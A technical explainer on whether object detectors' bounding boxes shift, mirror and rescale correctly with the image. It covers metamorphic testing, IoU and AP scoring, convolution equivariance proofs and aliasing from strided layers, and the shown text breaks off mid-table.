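# Bounding-box equivariance under translation, flipping and scaling in object detectors

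## What does it mean for a box to follow the image?

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns rectangles, called bounding boxes, around the things it finds, each with a class label such as "car" and a confidence score. For example, a detector might find one other car in a 1280-pixel-wide photograph from a car's front camera and draw a box around it, 60 pixels wide and 40 high. Shifting the photograph three pixels to the right should move the box three pixels to the right. Mirroring the photograph should move the box to the other side of the frame along with the car. Halving the photograph's width and height should shrink the box to 30 by 20 pixels. Researchers call this property equivariance, meaning that transforming the input transforms the output in the corresponding way.

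Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, found that modern detectors of several designs are sensitive to a shift of a single pixel, even though equivariance sounds like a property almost any detector would have.

### Three formulas

The coordinates (x1, y1, x2, y2) give the positions of a box's left, top, right and bottom edges, in pixels from the top left corner of the image. The car's box is (200, 300, 260, 340).

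| Change to the image | Where the box should go | The car's box becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Shift right by a and down by b | (x1 + a, y1 + b, x2 + a, y2 + b) | (203, 300, 263, 340), for a = 3 and b = 0 |
| Mirror left to right, in an image of width W | (W − x2, y1, W − x1, y2) | (1020, 300, 1080, 340), for W = 1280 |
| Resize by a factor s | (s·x1, s·y1, s·x2, s·y2) | (100, 150, 130, 170), for s = ½ |

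The mirror formula is the easiest to get wrong. Mirroring swaps the sides of the box, so the new left edge comes from the old right edge. The formula also depends on the coordinate convention. In Detectron2's *Source code for fvcore.transforms.transform*, part of a widely used open-source detection library, coordinates measure position along the image from 0 to its width W rather than counting pixels, so an edge at x moves to W − x. A program that numbers its pixels from 0 to W − 1 needs W − 1 − x instead. Mixing the two conventions shifts every mirrored box by one pixel, which looks just like a fault in the detector.

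All three rows are cases of one equation:

D(Tx) = T′D(x)

Here D is the detector, x the image, T the change to the image and T′ the matching change to the boxes. On the left side, the image is changed and then the detector runs. On the right side, the detector runs on the original image and simple arithmetic then moves its boxes. *Geometric Deep Learning and Equivariant Neural Networks* (Gerken, Aronsson and colleagues, 2021) defines equivariance by this equation. T and T′ are usually different operations, because T rearranges or resamples a million pixels while T′ adjusts four numbers per box.

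If T′ leaves the output unchanged, the equation becomes D(Tx) = D(x), and the property is invariance. Class labels should be invariant, since a mirrored car is still a car. A detector also needs equivariance, because a fully invariant one would report the same box wherever the car was. Gerken and colleagues describe each detection by position, width, height and confidence, (x, y, w, h, c), and a shift by (x′, y′) should turn it into (x + x′, y + y′, w, h, c). Mirroring also changes only the position. Resizing changes position, width and height, and ideally leaves the label and score unchanged, at least while the car is large enough to recognise.

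### A check that needs no answer key

The usual way to test a detector is to have people draw the correct boxes on a few thousand images and count how often the detector agrees. But a driving system has to process millions of other images, and nobody can draw the correct boxes on all of them. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever supplies the expected answer. Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022), in *Testing Deep Learning Models*, list it among the main obstacles to testing neural networks.

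A method for testing programs without knowing the correct output predates modern detectors. *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), by Chen, Cheung and Yiu, considers a program that finds the shortest path between two points of a network. On a large network, nobody can easily tell whether the answer is right. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program gives different distances for the two directions, it has a bug.

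A required relation of this kind between a program's outputs on related inputs is called a metamorphic relation. Spieker and Gotlieb (2019), in *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits*, applied the idea to detectors. Their test transformations included mirroring, where flipping the image from left to right must flip the boxes too. The tester runs the detector on any frame from any camera and again on a transformed copy, moves the first set of boxes by the formula, and compares the result with the second set. A difference larger than a stated tolerance is a violation.

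A violation proves that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not which one, and Ahuja and colleagues note that both may be. Passing the check does not prove that a detector is accurate. A detector that never returns any boxes satisfies all three relations, and so does one that labels every car a boat. The relations are necessary conditions for correctness, to be used alongside accuracy tests.

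They still make good requirements, because an engineer can state them in advance and check them on any footage. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) sets out similar requirements for machine vision, called correctness-preservation and prediction-preservation. Under both, image changes that do not affect a human should not affect the system. The paper's experiments covered 13 image classifiers and left object detection for later. The box relations are closest to prediction-preservation because they also compare one output with another, but the predicted box has to be moved before the comparison.

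Testers have used other relations on detectors. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) pastes an extra object into an empty part of the scene and requires the detections of everything else to stay the same. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests traffic-light detectors for driving systems. One of its twelve transformations cuts a light out of the image, pastes it back some distance to the side and adds that distance to x1 and x2. The arithmetic is the same as for shifting the whole image, but only the light moves. Edits like these can leave visible traces, and Lu and colleagues judged 27.9% of their synthetic images unnatural, though this had little effect on the detectors' performance. Shifting a whole photograph requires no cutting and pasting, and the two images have identical content apart from the strip of new pixels at one edge, so the test itself is unlikely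 to be the cause of a violation.

### From pixels to boxes

Whether a detector can satisfy the relations depends on how it computes a box. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) described a design that still influences much of the field.

The image first goes through the backbone, a stack of convolutional layers that turns it into a feature grid. This is a coarser array than the image, and each of its points holds a long list of numbers describing the patch of image around it. The distance between neighbouring grid points, measured in input pixels, is the stride. A typical grid in Faster R-CNN had about 2,400 points. At each point the detector has nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. A small network, identical at every grid point, then produces two things for each anchor: a score for whether it contains an object, and four numbers that adjust the anchor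 to fit that object. With x and y for the centre of the box, w and h for its width and height, and the subscript a for the anchor, the four numbers are:

t_x = (x − x_a) / w_a, t_y = (y − y_a) / h_a, t_w = log(w / w_a), t_h = log(h / h_a)

The car's box has its centre at (230, 320). Suppose the best anchor is a 64-pixel square centred at (232, 312). The correct outputs are t_x = −2/64, or about −0.03, t_y = 8/64 = 0.125, t_w ≈ −0.06 and t_h ≈ −0.47. The network outputs these small corrections to the anchor rather than coordinates such as 200 or 260, and the anchor stays where it is when the image moves. After the three-pixel shift, the same anchor needs t_x = 1/64, or about +0.02, which the network must compute from slightly different features.

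Ren and colleagues write that if an object moves, "the proposal should translate". They say their method guarantees this, but note in a footnote that the guarantee holds only up to the network's total stride.

In Faster R-CNN, the adjusted anchors are proposals that a second module classifies and refines. Neighbouring anchors tend to produce several boxes for one car, so a last step, non-maximum suppression (NMS), keeps the highest-scoring box and discards others that overlap it heavily.

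Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace in *Ultralytics YOLO26* how later designs dropped parts of this pipeline. One-stage detectors such as SSD, RetinaNet and the early YOLO models skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes straight from the grid. Anchor-free detectors such as FCOS and YOLOv8 replace the reference boxes with grid points. (The word "anchor" often means either, as it does here.) YOLOv10 and YOLO26 learn to give one prediction per object and can run without NMS. DETR and its descendants, which use a transformer to predict the whole set of boxes at once, can also run without it. Most convolutional detectors still relied on NMS in mid-2026, according to Jocher and colleagues.

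### Measuring agreement between boxes

Boxes rarely match exactly, so comparing them requires a measure of closeness. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0.

Suppose the photograph moves three pixels to the right but the detector's box around a nearby car stays at (200, 300, 260, 340). This box and the correct one share 57 columns of pixels and together cover 63. Their heights match, so the IoU is 57/63, or about 0.90. The same three-pixel error can be much more serious for a distant car only 12 pixels wide, because the IoU is then 9/15, or 0.60.

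IoU is also the basis of average precision (AP), the usual accuracy score for detectors. Unlike the relations, AP needs hand-drawn boxes. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, set out the calculation, which runs separately for each class:

1. Match each true box to at most one detection of the same class, with an IoU above some threshold, usually 0.5. Matched detections are true positives and all the rest are false positives.
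2. Pool the detections from every image and sort them by confidence, highest first.
3. Go down the list, computing precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true boxes found so far).
4. Smooth the precision values so that they never rise as recall grows, and take the area under the resulting curve.

Suppose there are two cars and three detections with confidences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the second detection is false. As the detections are added in order of confidence, precision is 1, 1/2, 2/3 and recall is 1/2, 1/2, 1. After smoothing, precision is 1 over the first half of the recall range and 2/3 over the second, so average precision (AP) is about 0.83. If the false detection had come last, AP would have been 1. AP therefore depends on the order of the confidences as well as on the boxes, so a transformation that only reorders the confidences can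 change AP without moving any box.

According to *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019), AP came into use with the VOC2007 benchmark, and a threshold of 0.5 was the norm for years. This version is called AP50. The later COCO benchmark averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, which rewards tighter boxes. Strictly, the mean over all classes is mAP, but many papers call it AP.

### What convolution guarantees

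Convolutional networks have a reputation for handling shifts well, and there is a proof behind it. A convolutional layer slides a small filter of weights over its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. Call the input f and the filter ψ. The output at position x is

(f ⋆ ψ)(x) = Σ f(y) ψ(y − x)

where the sum runs over every grid point y. Now shift the input by t, which puts f(y − t) where f(y) used to be. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, show in a few steps what happens:

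Σ f(y − t) ψ(y − x) = Σ f(y) ψ(y + t − x) = Σ f(y) ψ(y − (x − t)) = (f ⋆ ψ)(x − t)

The first step replaces the summation variable y with y + t. The second regroups the terms to give the original output shifted by t. Shifting and filtering therefore give the same result in either order.

For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour turns the row 0, 0, 5, 9, 0, 0 into 0, 5, 4, −9, 0. If the row moves one place to the right, to 0, 0, 0, 5, 9, 0, the output also moves one place to the right, to 0, 0, 5, 4, −9.

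The function that networks apply between convolutions, such as setting negative values to zero, acts on each point separately, so it also commutes with shifts. If every layer commutes with shifts, the whole stack does too. The anchor formulas then imply that the boxes shift with the image. The car's features appear t pixels further along the grid, and the small network produces the same four corrections there. Adding them to an anchor t pixels further along gives a box t pixels further along.

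The proof assumes that the grid has no edges, so that renaming the variable drops nothing from the sum. It also assumes that the output exists at every position x − t, so the filter must be applied at every pixel (a stride of 1) and the shift must be a whole number of pixels. Real detectors break both assumptions because they pad the borders of the image with made-up values and their layers skip positions to save computation.

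There is no such proof for mirroring, even on an ideal grid. *E(2)-Equivariant Features in Machine Learning for Morphological Classification of Radio Galaxies* (2024) states that convolutions are not equivariant to rotations and reflections. For example, the mirrored row of pixels reads 0, 0, 9, 5, 0, 0, and the filter gives 0, 9, −4, −5, 0. The mirror image of the original output is 0, −9, 4, 5, 0, so every nonzero value has the wrong sign. A filter that responds to a left-hand edge responds differently to a right-hand one. Cohen and Welling show for rotations that a network can compensate by learning rotated copies of its filters, which makes the stack of feature maps equivariant although no single map is. Mirrored copies would do the same for flips, but ordinary convolution does not force a network to learn them.

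Resizing also breaks equivariance. *Just a Matter of Scale?* (2022) notes that the equation for convolution holds only when the scale factor is 1. If we double the row's length by repeating each pixel, the filter gives 5, 4 and −9 with zeros in between, whereas a stretched copy of the original output would be 5, 5, 4, 4, −9, −9. Anchors do not fix this. In Faster R-CNN, each of the nine anchor types has its own weights for adjusting the box. When the photograph shrinks by half and the car fits a smaller anchor better, a different set of weights produces its box, and only training can make the two sets agree.

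## When should the relation hold, and how is a violation scored?

The equation D(Tx) = T′D(x) treats the transformation T as a lossless operation on an infinite image. A real photograph has edges and a finite number of pixels, so shifting or resizing it can remove information the detector uses. A disagreement between the two sets of boxes counts against the detector only if the transformed image still contains the same evidence and the tester has transformed the original boxes correctly.

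### Shifts and the border

Shifting a photograph three pixels to the right inside a fixed frame pushes three columns of pixels out on the right and leaves three columns to fill on the left. In a 1280-pixel-wide frame, a car with the box (1240, 300, 1280, 340) touches the right edge. The formula moves the box to (1243, 300, 1283, 340), which extends past the image. Detectron2's function for moving boxes does not trim them at the border, so the application must decide whether to do so. If the tester forgets to trim the expected box, a perfect detector that returns (1243, 300, 1280, 340) gets an IoU of 37/40, or about 0.93, instead of 1.

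Manfredi and Wang avoid cutting off part of the photograph by pasting all of it onto a larger black canvas and moving it within that canvas. If the canvas is one pixel wider and one pixel taller than the photograph, the complete picture fits in four positions. However, the canvas adds a black margin with a hard edge, which ordinary photographs do not have, so the detector may behave a little differently than it does in actual use.

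Cropping keeps the input natural because every window is full of real pixels. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) resizes each image to 800 by 800 pixels, cuts two random windows of 736 by 736 from it, and compares only the detections in the region they share. The windows can be up to 64 pixels apart in each direction. However, each window contains a strip of scenery that the other lacks, and a detector may legitimately use scenery to recognise an object. An object that one window cuts in half is also not a fair test. The canvas is therefore better for isolating the effect of a small shift, while crops are closer to real camera images.

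### Resampling

Shifting an image by a whole number of pixels copies every value exactly, but a half-pixel shift requires estimating values between the existing ones, usually by averaging neighbours. Shifting the row 0, 0, 5, 9, 0, 0 half a pixel to the right this way gives 0, 0, 2.5, 7, 4.5, 0. The peak drops from 9 to 7, and shifting the row back gives 0, 1.25, 4.75, 5.75, 2.25, 0 rather than the original. *The Devil is in the Details* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a paper on locating people's joints in images, calls this loss irreversible and cumulative and recommends interpolating as rarely as possible. A test with half-pixel shifts therefore measures the response to a slight blur as well as to the shift.

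Resizing nearly always involves interpolation, and shrinking also destroys detail. According to the sampling theorem, which Zou and colleagues summarise, a grid needs at least two samples per cycle to represent a pattern. Stripes one pixel wide, such as 0, 9, 0, 9, 0, 9, are at that limit. Keeping every second pixel turns them solid black or white, depending on which pixels are kept, and averaging pairs turns them grey, so no detector can recover the stripes from the smaller image.

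A detector can fairly be expected to satisfy the scaling relation only while the object remains large enough to recognise. *Rethinking Intersection Over Union for Small Object Detection in Few-Shot Regime* (Le Jeune and Mokraoui, 2023) describes the size classes of the COCO benchmark, in which an object is small if the square root of its box's area is at most 32 pixels, and large if it is above 96. The 60-by-40 car from the first example comes to about 49 pixels, which makes it medium, but halving the photograph's width and height makes it small. A distant car 12 pixels wide shrinks to 3 pixels in a quarter-size copy, and a detector that misses it there is not obviously at fault. In a heavily shrunken image, a box in the wrong place is better evidence of a fault than a missing one.

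A detector's software can also undo the tester's scaling, because many detectors resize every input before the network receives it. *Demystify Transformers & Convolutions in Modern Image Deep Networks* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2022) uses a common setting for detection, in which the shorter side becomes 800 pixels unless that would push the longer side past 1,333. A 1280-by-720 photograph then becomes 1333 by 750. If a tester first halves it to 640 by 360, the software enlarges it to 1333 by 750 again. The network receives the car at the same size both times, once sharp and once blurred, so the test measures almost nothing about scale. The tester has to resize after this step, switch the step off, or paste the shrunken photograph onto a canvas of the original size.

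The same step also affects shifts. It enlarges the 1280-pixel photograph by a factor of 1.04, so a three-pixel shift on the canvas becomes a shift of about 3.1 pixels at the network's input. Because this is not a whole number of pixels, the network no longer receives the exact shifted copy that the tester set up.

### Mirrors

Mirroring only reorders pixels, so it loses nothing, but it changes the meaning of the picture. Writing becomes unreadable, and a sign for a left bend becomes a sign for a right bend. Lu and colleagues work with traffic-light labels that include the direction a light controls, such as "go-left", and they keep the red lamp in a horizontal light on the left. A mirror image puts the red lamp on the right and turns the left arrow into a right arrow. The box should still move to the mirrored position, but the label should change.

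Flipping a street image horizontally puts the traffic on the other side of the road. Such streets exist, so it is reasonable to expect a detector's boxes to be mirrored along with the cars. A developer whose vehicles will only drive in one country might still decide that the case is irrelevant.

A correct program uses both pixel conventions. It moves pixels with W − 1 − x, as in NVIDIA's documentation for an image-flipping operator, and box edges, which lie between pixels, with W − x. The car's box covers pixel columns 200 to 259, so its edges are at 200 and 260. After a 1280-pixel-wide image is flipped, the box covers columns 1020 to 1079 and has edges at 1020 and 1080. Applying the pixel formula to the edges puts them at 1019 and 1079 instead. This mistake lowers the IoU to 59/61, or 0.97, for this car and to 11/13, or 0.85, for a car 12 pixels wide, even when the detector makes no error.

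Flipping a box that covers the entire image reveals the mistake. The box should map onto itself, but the wrong formula puts its left edge at −1. Flipping a box twice does not reveal the mistake, since both formulas return the box to where it started.

Huang and colleagues found a closely related error in leading human pose-estimation systems. The systems measured image size by counting pixels rather than the intervals between them, which misaligned the results from the flipped and original images. Several teams had compensated by shifting the flipped result one pixel, without explaining why. Fixing this error and a second fault in the data processing raised one system's AP from 73.5 to 75.2.

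### Matching the boxes

Once both sets of boxes are in the same coordinates, the tester has to decide which box corresponds to which. IoU is the same whether the boxes are compared in the original image's coordinates or the changed image's. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2019) prove in *Generating Positive Bounding Boxes for Balanced Training of Object Detectors* that shifting or scaling two boxes together does not change their IoU. Mirroring does not change it either, because it preserves areas.

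Each box should have at most one partner, because otherwise one box in the changed image could match two in the original and hide a lost detection. Greedy matching, which repeatedly pairs the two remaining boxes that overlap most, can go wrong in a crowd. Suppose two people stand close together and every box is 100 pixels wide and equally high. The boxes from the original have their left edges at 100 and 128, and those from the changed image at 82 and 110. Greedy matching first pairs 100 with 110, at an IoU of 0.82, which leaves 128 with 82, at only 0.37. Pairing 100 with 82 and 128 with 110 instead gives 0.69 for both. With a tolerance of 0.5, only the greedy pairing produces a violation.

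Nguyen, Rezatofighi and colleagues (2020), in *How Trustworthy are Performance Evaluations for Basic Vision Tasks?*, recommend a score that finds the best assignment and also charges for boxes without a partner. Its name is optimal sub-pattern assignment (OSPA). For m boxes in the smaller set and n in the larger, it is

OSPA = (smallest possible sum of 1 − IoU over m pairs + (n − m)) / n

If three boxes are matched at IoUs of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 and a fourth has no match, the OSPA score is (0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.35, where 0 is perfect agreement. Most of that comes from the missing box, which seems right, since losing a car is worse than shifting its box. The benchmark *JRDB* (2019), which tests how well robots detect people around them, reports OSPA alongside AP because OSPA needs no IoU threshold.

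Confidence cut-offs also cause problems. Detectors return many low-scoring boxes, and testers usually discard those below some value. With a cut-off of 0.4, a box whose score drops from 0.41 to 0.39 disappears from the comparison, although hardly anything has changed. Nguyen and colleagues describe a way to reduce this effect by treating the score as a third dimension, so that each box becomes a block as tall as its confidence. Two blocks with identical bases and heights of 0.41 and 0.39 overlap by 95%.

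### How much drift to allow

None of the studies requires exact equality. In *Generate Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025) test detectors that combine laser scans from several vehicles. They reject strict equality because slight drift would cause many false alarms, and instead use a looser criterion based on average precision (AP), as Lu and colleagues do for traffic lights.

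The choice of limit is largely a matter of habit. Nguyen and colleagues call the usual IoU threshold of 0.5 rather arbitrary and give an example with five people in a scene. One detector finds four of them at an IoU of 0.8, another finds four at 0.55, a third finds only one person but does so perfectly, and the last finds all five at 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, the first two detectors score the same. Above 0.8, the detector that found one person scores highest, and below 0.3, the detector with the loosest boxes does. Their example concerns accuracy, but a ranking of detectors by equivariance can change with the tolerance in the same way.

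A fixed tolerance is also much harder on small objects. If a square box with sides of n pixels is off by e pixels both across and down, then

IoU = (n − e)² / (2n² − (n − e)²)

| Size of box | IoU, one pixel off diagonally | IoU, four pixels off diagonally |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 36 × 36 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

The values for the 6-pixel and 36-pixel boxes come from an example in *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021), and the others follow from the formula. A one-pixel diagonal error is a violation for square boxes less than 38 pixels wide when the tolerance is 0.9, but only for those less than 6 pixels wide when it is 0.5.

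This would not matter if detectors made errors in proportion to the size of the object, because IoU depends only on the ratio of error to size. Le Jeune and Mokraoui measured that ratio for a detector trained on aerial photographs and found that it rises as objects get smaller. They propose raising IoU to a power that is lower for small boxes. With the settings in their analysis, the score for the 10-pixel box with a one-pixel error rises from 0.68 to about 0.80, while the score for the 100-pixel box hardly changes. People in their user study agreed with this score more than with plain IoU.

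Wang and colleagues use a score that depends only on the error in pixels when two boxes have the same size, so a one-pixel error has the same effect on the score for small and large boxes. Unlike IoU, this score changes when both boxes are scaled, so a tester who uses it for the resizing relation has to state which image's coordinates the comparison uses. Many readers will find it simpler to keep IoU and look at small, medium and large objects separately.

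### Three published scores

**AP variation.** Manfredi and Wang wanted a measure that covers every predicted box, including false detections on the background. Their measure starts from several slightly shifted copies of each image in a labelled test set. It then asks how high the AP of the whole set could be if someone picked the most favourable copy of each image, and how low it could be with the least favourable. AP variation is the difference:

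ΔAP = AP_best − AP_worst

AP ranks the detections from all images together, so whether a shifted copy of one image helps depends on the detections in the others, and the best copy of each image cannot be picked separately. Shifts of 0 to M pixels horizontally and vertically give (M + 1)² copies per image, so N images have (M + 1)^(2N) combinations. For the 5,000 validation images of COCO and a maximum shift of one pixel, that is 2^10000.

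Manfredi and Wang therefore use a greedy search:

1. Start with the unshifted copy of every image.
2. Take one image, try each of its copies while all other images stay as they are, and keep the copy that gives the highest AP50.
3. Do the same for the next image, until the end of the set.
4. Repeat the whole search, now keeping the copy that gives the lowest AP50.

Each search takes 20,000 AP calculations for COCO. One pass was enough because further passes changed the difference by less than 1%. A greedy search may miss the true best and worst combinations, so the result can only understate the AP50 gap.

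AP variation, like AP, needs hand-drawn boxes. It describes the best and worst cases rather than a typical shift. The true gap between them cannot shrink as the maximum shift increases, because the larger set of shifted copies contains the smaller one. AP50 does not change when a predicted box drifts but keeps an IoU above 0.5 with the true box.

**Share of matched boxes across two crops.** Zou and colleagues run the detector on their two windows and take the detections in the shared region. They match each detection in the first window to the one in the second that overlaps it most, and count the first window's detection as consistent if the IoU is above 0.9. Each detection in the second window can be matched only once. The score is the average percentage of consistent detections over all image pairs, and computing it requires no labels. Zou and colleagues compute it for both boxes and object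 outlines.

The score is the percentage of detections in the first window that have a match in the second, so it depends on which window comes first. If the first window has three detections, the second has five, and all three are matched, the score is 100%. With the windows swapped, it would be 60%. Since the windows are random, this should even out over many images. The threshold of 0.9 matters more because of its effect on boxes under 38 pixels.

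**AP against the detector's own boxes.** Hu and colleagues measure consistency under resizing, with factors from 0.25 to 3 in steps of 0.25. They map the boxes from the resized image back to the original resolution, then calculate AP with the detector's boxes on the original image in place of the hand-drawn ones. This method also needs no labels. The score measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a detector that mistakes a shadow for a car at the original size must repeat the mistake at every other size to get a perfect score.

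### What a violation proves

Guo and colleagues write that violations "often indicate potential errors". For boxes, it is possible to be more exact. Take 1 − IoU as the distance between two boxes, so that identical boxes are at distance 0 and separate ones at distance 1. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from A to B by way of a third box C is never shorter than going directly. Kosub (2016), in *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance*, gives a short proof ("Jaccard distance" is the general name for 1 − IoU). Writing |A| for the area of A, ∩ for the overlap and ∪ for the total area covered, its main steps are:

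IoU(A, C) + IoU(C, B)
= (|A ∩ C| · |B ∪ C| + |A ∪ C| · |B ∩ C|) / (|A ∪ C| · |B ∪ C|)
≤ |C| · (|A| + |B|) / (|C| · |A ∪ B|)
= (|A| + |B|) / |A ∪ B|
= 1 + IoU(A, B)

In the middle step, the numerator can only grow and the denominator can only shrink, because |A ∪ B| + |A ∩ B| = |A| + |B|. The last step uses the same rule, and rearranging the result gives the triangle inequality. Kosub's paper is mainly about finite sets, but *TGOSPA Metric Parameters Selection and Evaluation for Visual Multi-object Tracking* (2024) points out that the argument also covers areas and bounding boxes.

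Now let A be the box from the original image after the tester has moved it, B the box from the changed image, and C the true box. If A and B disagree by v, then

v ≤ (error of A) + (error of B)

so at least one of the errors is v/2 or more. For example, if the two boxes around a car have an IoU of only 0.6, then v is 0.4, and at least one of them has an IoU of 0.8 or less with the true box. Nobody has to know where the true box is. The bound holds for any rectangle one might accept as correct, provided it moves with the image.

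This bound assumes that both boxes belong to the same object and that the tester's arithmetic is right. If a wrong pixel convention shifts the moved box by a distance u, the guaranteed error falls to (v − u)/2.

Since v cannot exceed 1, the bound never guarantees an error above 0.5. Disagreement shows that at least one box would fail an accuracy threshold of τ only if v is greater than 2(1 − τ). For a threshold of 0.9, the two boxes must have an IoU below 0.8. For AP50, no disagreement between two matched boxes is large enough. For example, if one box covers exactly the left half of a car and the other exactly the right half, they do not overlap, yet each has an IoU of 0.5 with the true box, and AP50 counts either one as correct.

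Missing boxes and changed labels don't need this calculation, because if the car is equally visible in both images, one of the answers is wrong.

Two boxes can agree and still share an error. A detector that always draws its boxes ten pixels too far to the left passes every shift test. Mirroring the image exposes the error, because the mirrored original box is ten pixels too far right, while the box detected in the mirrored image is ten pixels too far left. But a detector that never returns any boxes satisfies all three relations, and the scores don't reveal its failure either. Its OSPA distance and AP variation are both 0, and there are no boxes from which to calculate the share that match.

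## Why does a one-pixel shift change the boxes?

The proof that convolution commutes with shifts doesn't cover detectors, because their backbones shrink the feature grid several times. A pooling layer replaces each small group of values with one value, and a strided convolution applies its filter only at every second position. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) notes that shrinking the grid saves computation and lets each later filter cover more of the image. It identifies these two operations, rather than convolution itself, as the ones that break shift equivariance.

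### Keeping every second value

Zou and colleagues give an example using the row of pixels 001100110011. Max pooling with a window of 2 and a stride of 2 splits the row into pairs and keeps the larger value of each. The pairs are 00, 11, 00, 11, 00, 11, so the result is 010101. If the row shifts one place to the left, and the pixel that drops off the left end returns on the right, the row becomes 011001100110. The pairs are then 01, 10, 01, 10, 01, 10, so the result is 111111, which no longer shows the stripes that are still in the input.

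Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, splits max pooling into two steps to find where it loses equivariance. The first step replaces each value with the larger of itself and its right-hand neighbour. This turns the original row into 011101110111 and the moved row into 111011101110, which is the same pattern one place further left, so this step is equivariant. The second step breaks equivariance by keeping only every second value, which leaves 010101 from the original row and 111111 from the moved row.

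In *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gabot, Lim and colleagues (2025) write the discarding step as D(z)[n] = z[pn], where z is the row and p the stride. The layer keeps the same positions even when the image moves, so with a stride of 2, a one-pixel shift makes it keep the values it previously discarded. The image's offset relative to the kept positions is called the sampling phase. In a two-dimensional image, a stride of 2 has four possible phases, two in each direction, and a stride of 8 has 64.

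A change of phase does little harm if neighbouring values are similar. The limit is the sampling theorem's minimum of two samples per cycle. The repeating row 0111 contains detail that is too fine for a stride of 2, as becomes clear when we split it into a constant and two waves:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wave with a four-pixel cycle | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
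| Wave with a two-pixel cycle | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two-pixel wave contributes −0.25 both times if the layer keeps positions 1 and 3, and +0.25 both times if it keeps positions 2 and 4. This distortion, called aliasing, turns the alternation into a constant that later layers cannot distinguish from a real difference in brightness. Zhang gives the example of wheels in films, which seem to spin backwards because the camera takes too few frames per turn. The four-pixel wave is at the theorem's limit, so it survives in full at one phase and vanishes at the other.

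### Which shifts remain exact

A few shifts escape the problem. If the image moves by t pixels, the layer's output at point n becomes

z[pn − t] = z[p(n − t/p)]

A layer with stride p keeps every p-th value and discards the rest. When its input shifts by t points, the output shifts by t/p points with its values unchanged if t/p is a whole number. Otherwise, the layer keeps values that it discarded before the shift. A stride-2 layer therefore preserves its output values under even shifts. For a second stride-2 layer to do the same, the image must shift by a multiple of four pixels, and each further stride-2 layer doubles that number.

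Zhang confirmed this inside VGG, an image classifier with five pooling layers, by comparing its feature grids at every possible shift. The test images and the filters wrapped around at the edges, so borders could not cause any differences. The grids moved exactly with the image up to the first subsampling step. After that step, they did so only when the shift was a multiple of two pixels, and each further step doubled the required multiple.

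In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) point out that signal-processing researchers had stated in 1992 that equivariance is guaranteed only for shifts that are multiples of every subsampling factor. One of the classifiers Azulay and Weiss tested has a total subsampling factor of 60, so only one in 3,600 shifts meets this condition.

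The same calculation works for RetinaNet, the one-stage detector that Lin, Goyal and colleagues introduced in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017). It predicts boxes from five feature grids, P3 to P7, with strides from 8 to 128, using finer grids for smaller objects. P3 has a stride of 8, but it isn't exact for every multiple of eight pixels, because RetinaNet also passes information from coarser grids to finer ones. P3 and P4 therefore both depend on features with a stride of 32. P6 and P7 come from further strided convolutions and pass no information to the finer grids.

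| Grid | Stride | Exact for multiples of | Share of all whole-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | 8 | 32 pixels | 1 in 1,024 |
| P4 | 16 | 32 pixels | 1 in 1,024 |
| P5 | 32 | 32 pixels | 1 in 1,024 |
| P6 | 64 | 64 pixels | 1 in 4,096 |
| P7 | 128 | 128 pixels | 1 in 16,384 |

For the whole detector to be exactly equivariant, the horizontal and vertical shifts must both be multiples of 128, the largest stride in use. The object must also be far enough from the border that padding does not affect its features. These shifts are measured in pixels at the network's input, so a 128-pixel shift of the photograph no longer meets the condition if the software resizes the image first.

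The same condition applies to detectors without anchor boxes. FCOS does not use them, but it predicts from five grids with the same strides as RetinaNet, according to *LipSSD* (2026).

### Why blurring first is not enough

For all other shifts there is no guarantee, and the size of the change depends on how much the layers alias. Azulay and Weiss argue that the change is often large because the designers of modern networks ignore the sampling theorem. They tested six trained classifiers on 1,000 images, and in some set-ups a one-pixel change altered the predicted label almost 30% of the time. When they trained simple classifiers on features from intermediate layers, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time for early layers and more often for deeper ones.

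Their term for features that obey the theorem is "shiftable". If r(x) is the strength of a feature at position x, and the layer keeps only the points x_i, the feature is shiftable when

r(x) = Σ B(x − x_i) r(x_i)

for some fixed curve B. In other words, the kept values are enough to recover all the discarded ones. Adding up both sides over every x gives

Σ r(x) = K Σ r(x_i)

where K is a constant. The left side does not change when the image moves, so the sum over the kept points does not change either. Many classifiers end by averaging their features over the whole grid, so shiftable features would make them stable.

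The textbook way to obtain shiftable features is to blur the grid before discarding values. Azulay and Weiss show with a single bright pixel why this is not enough in a neural network:

| Step | Bright pixel in position 4 | Bright pixel in position 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
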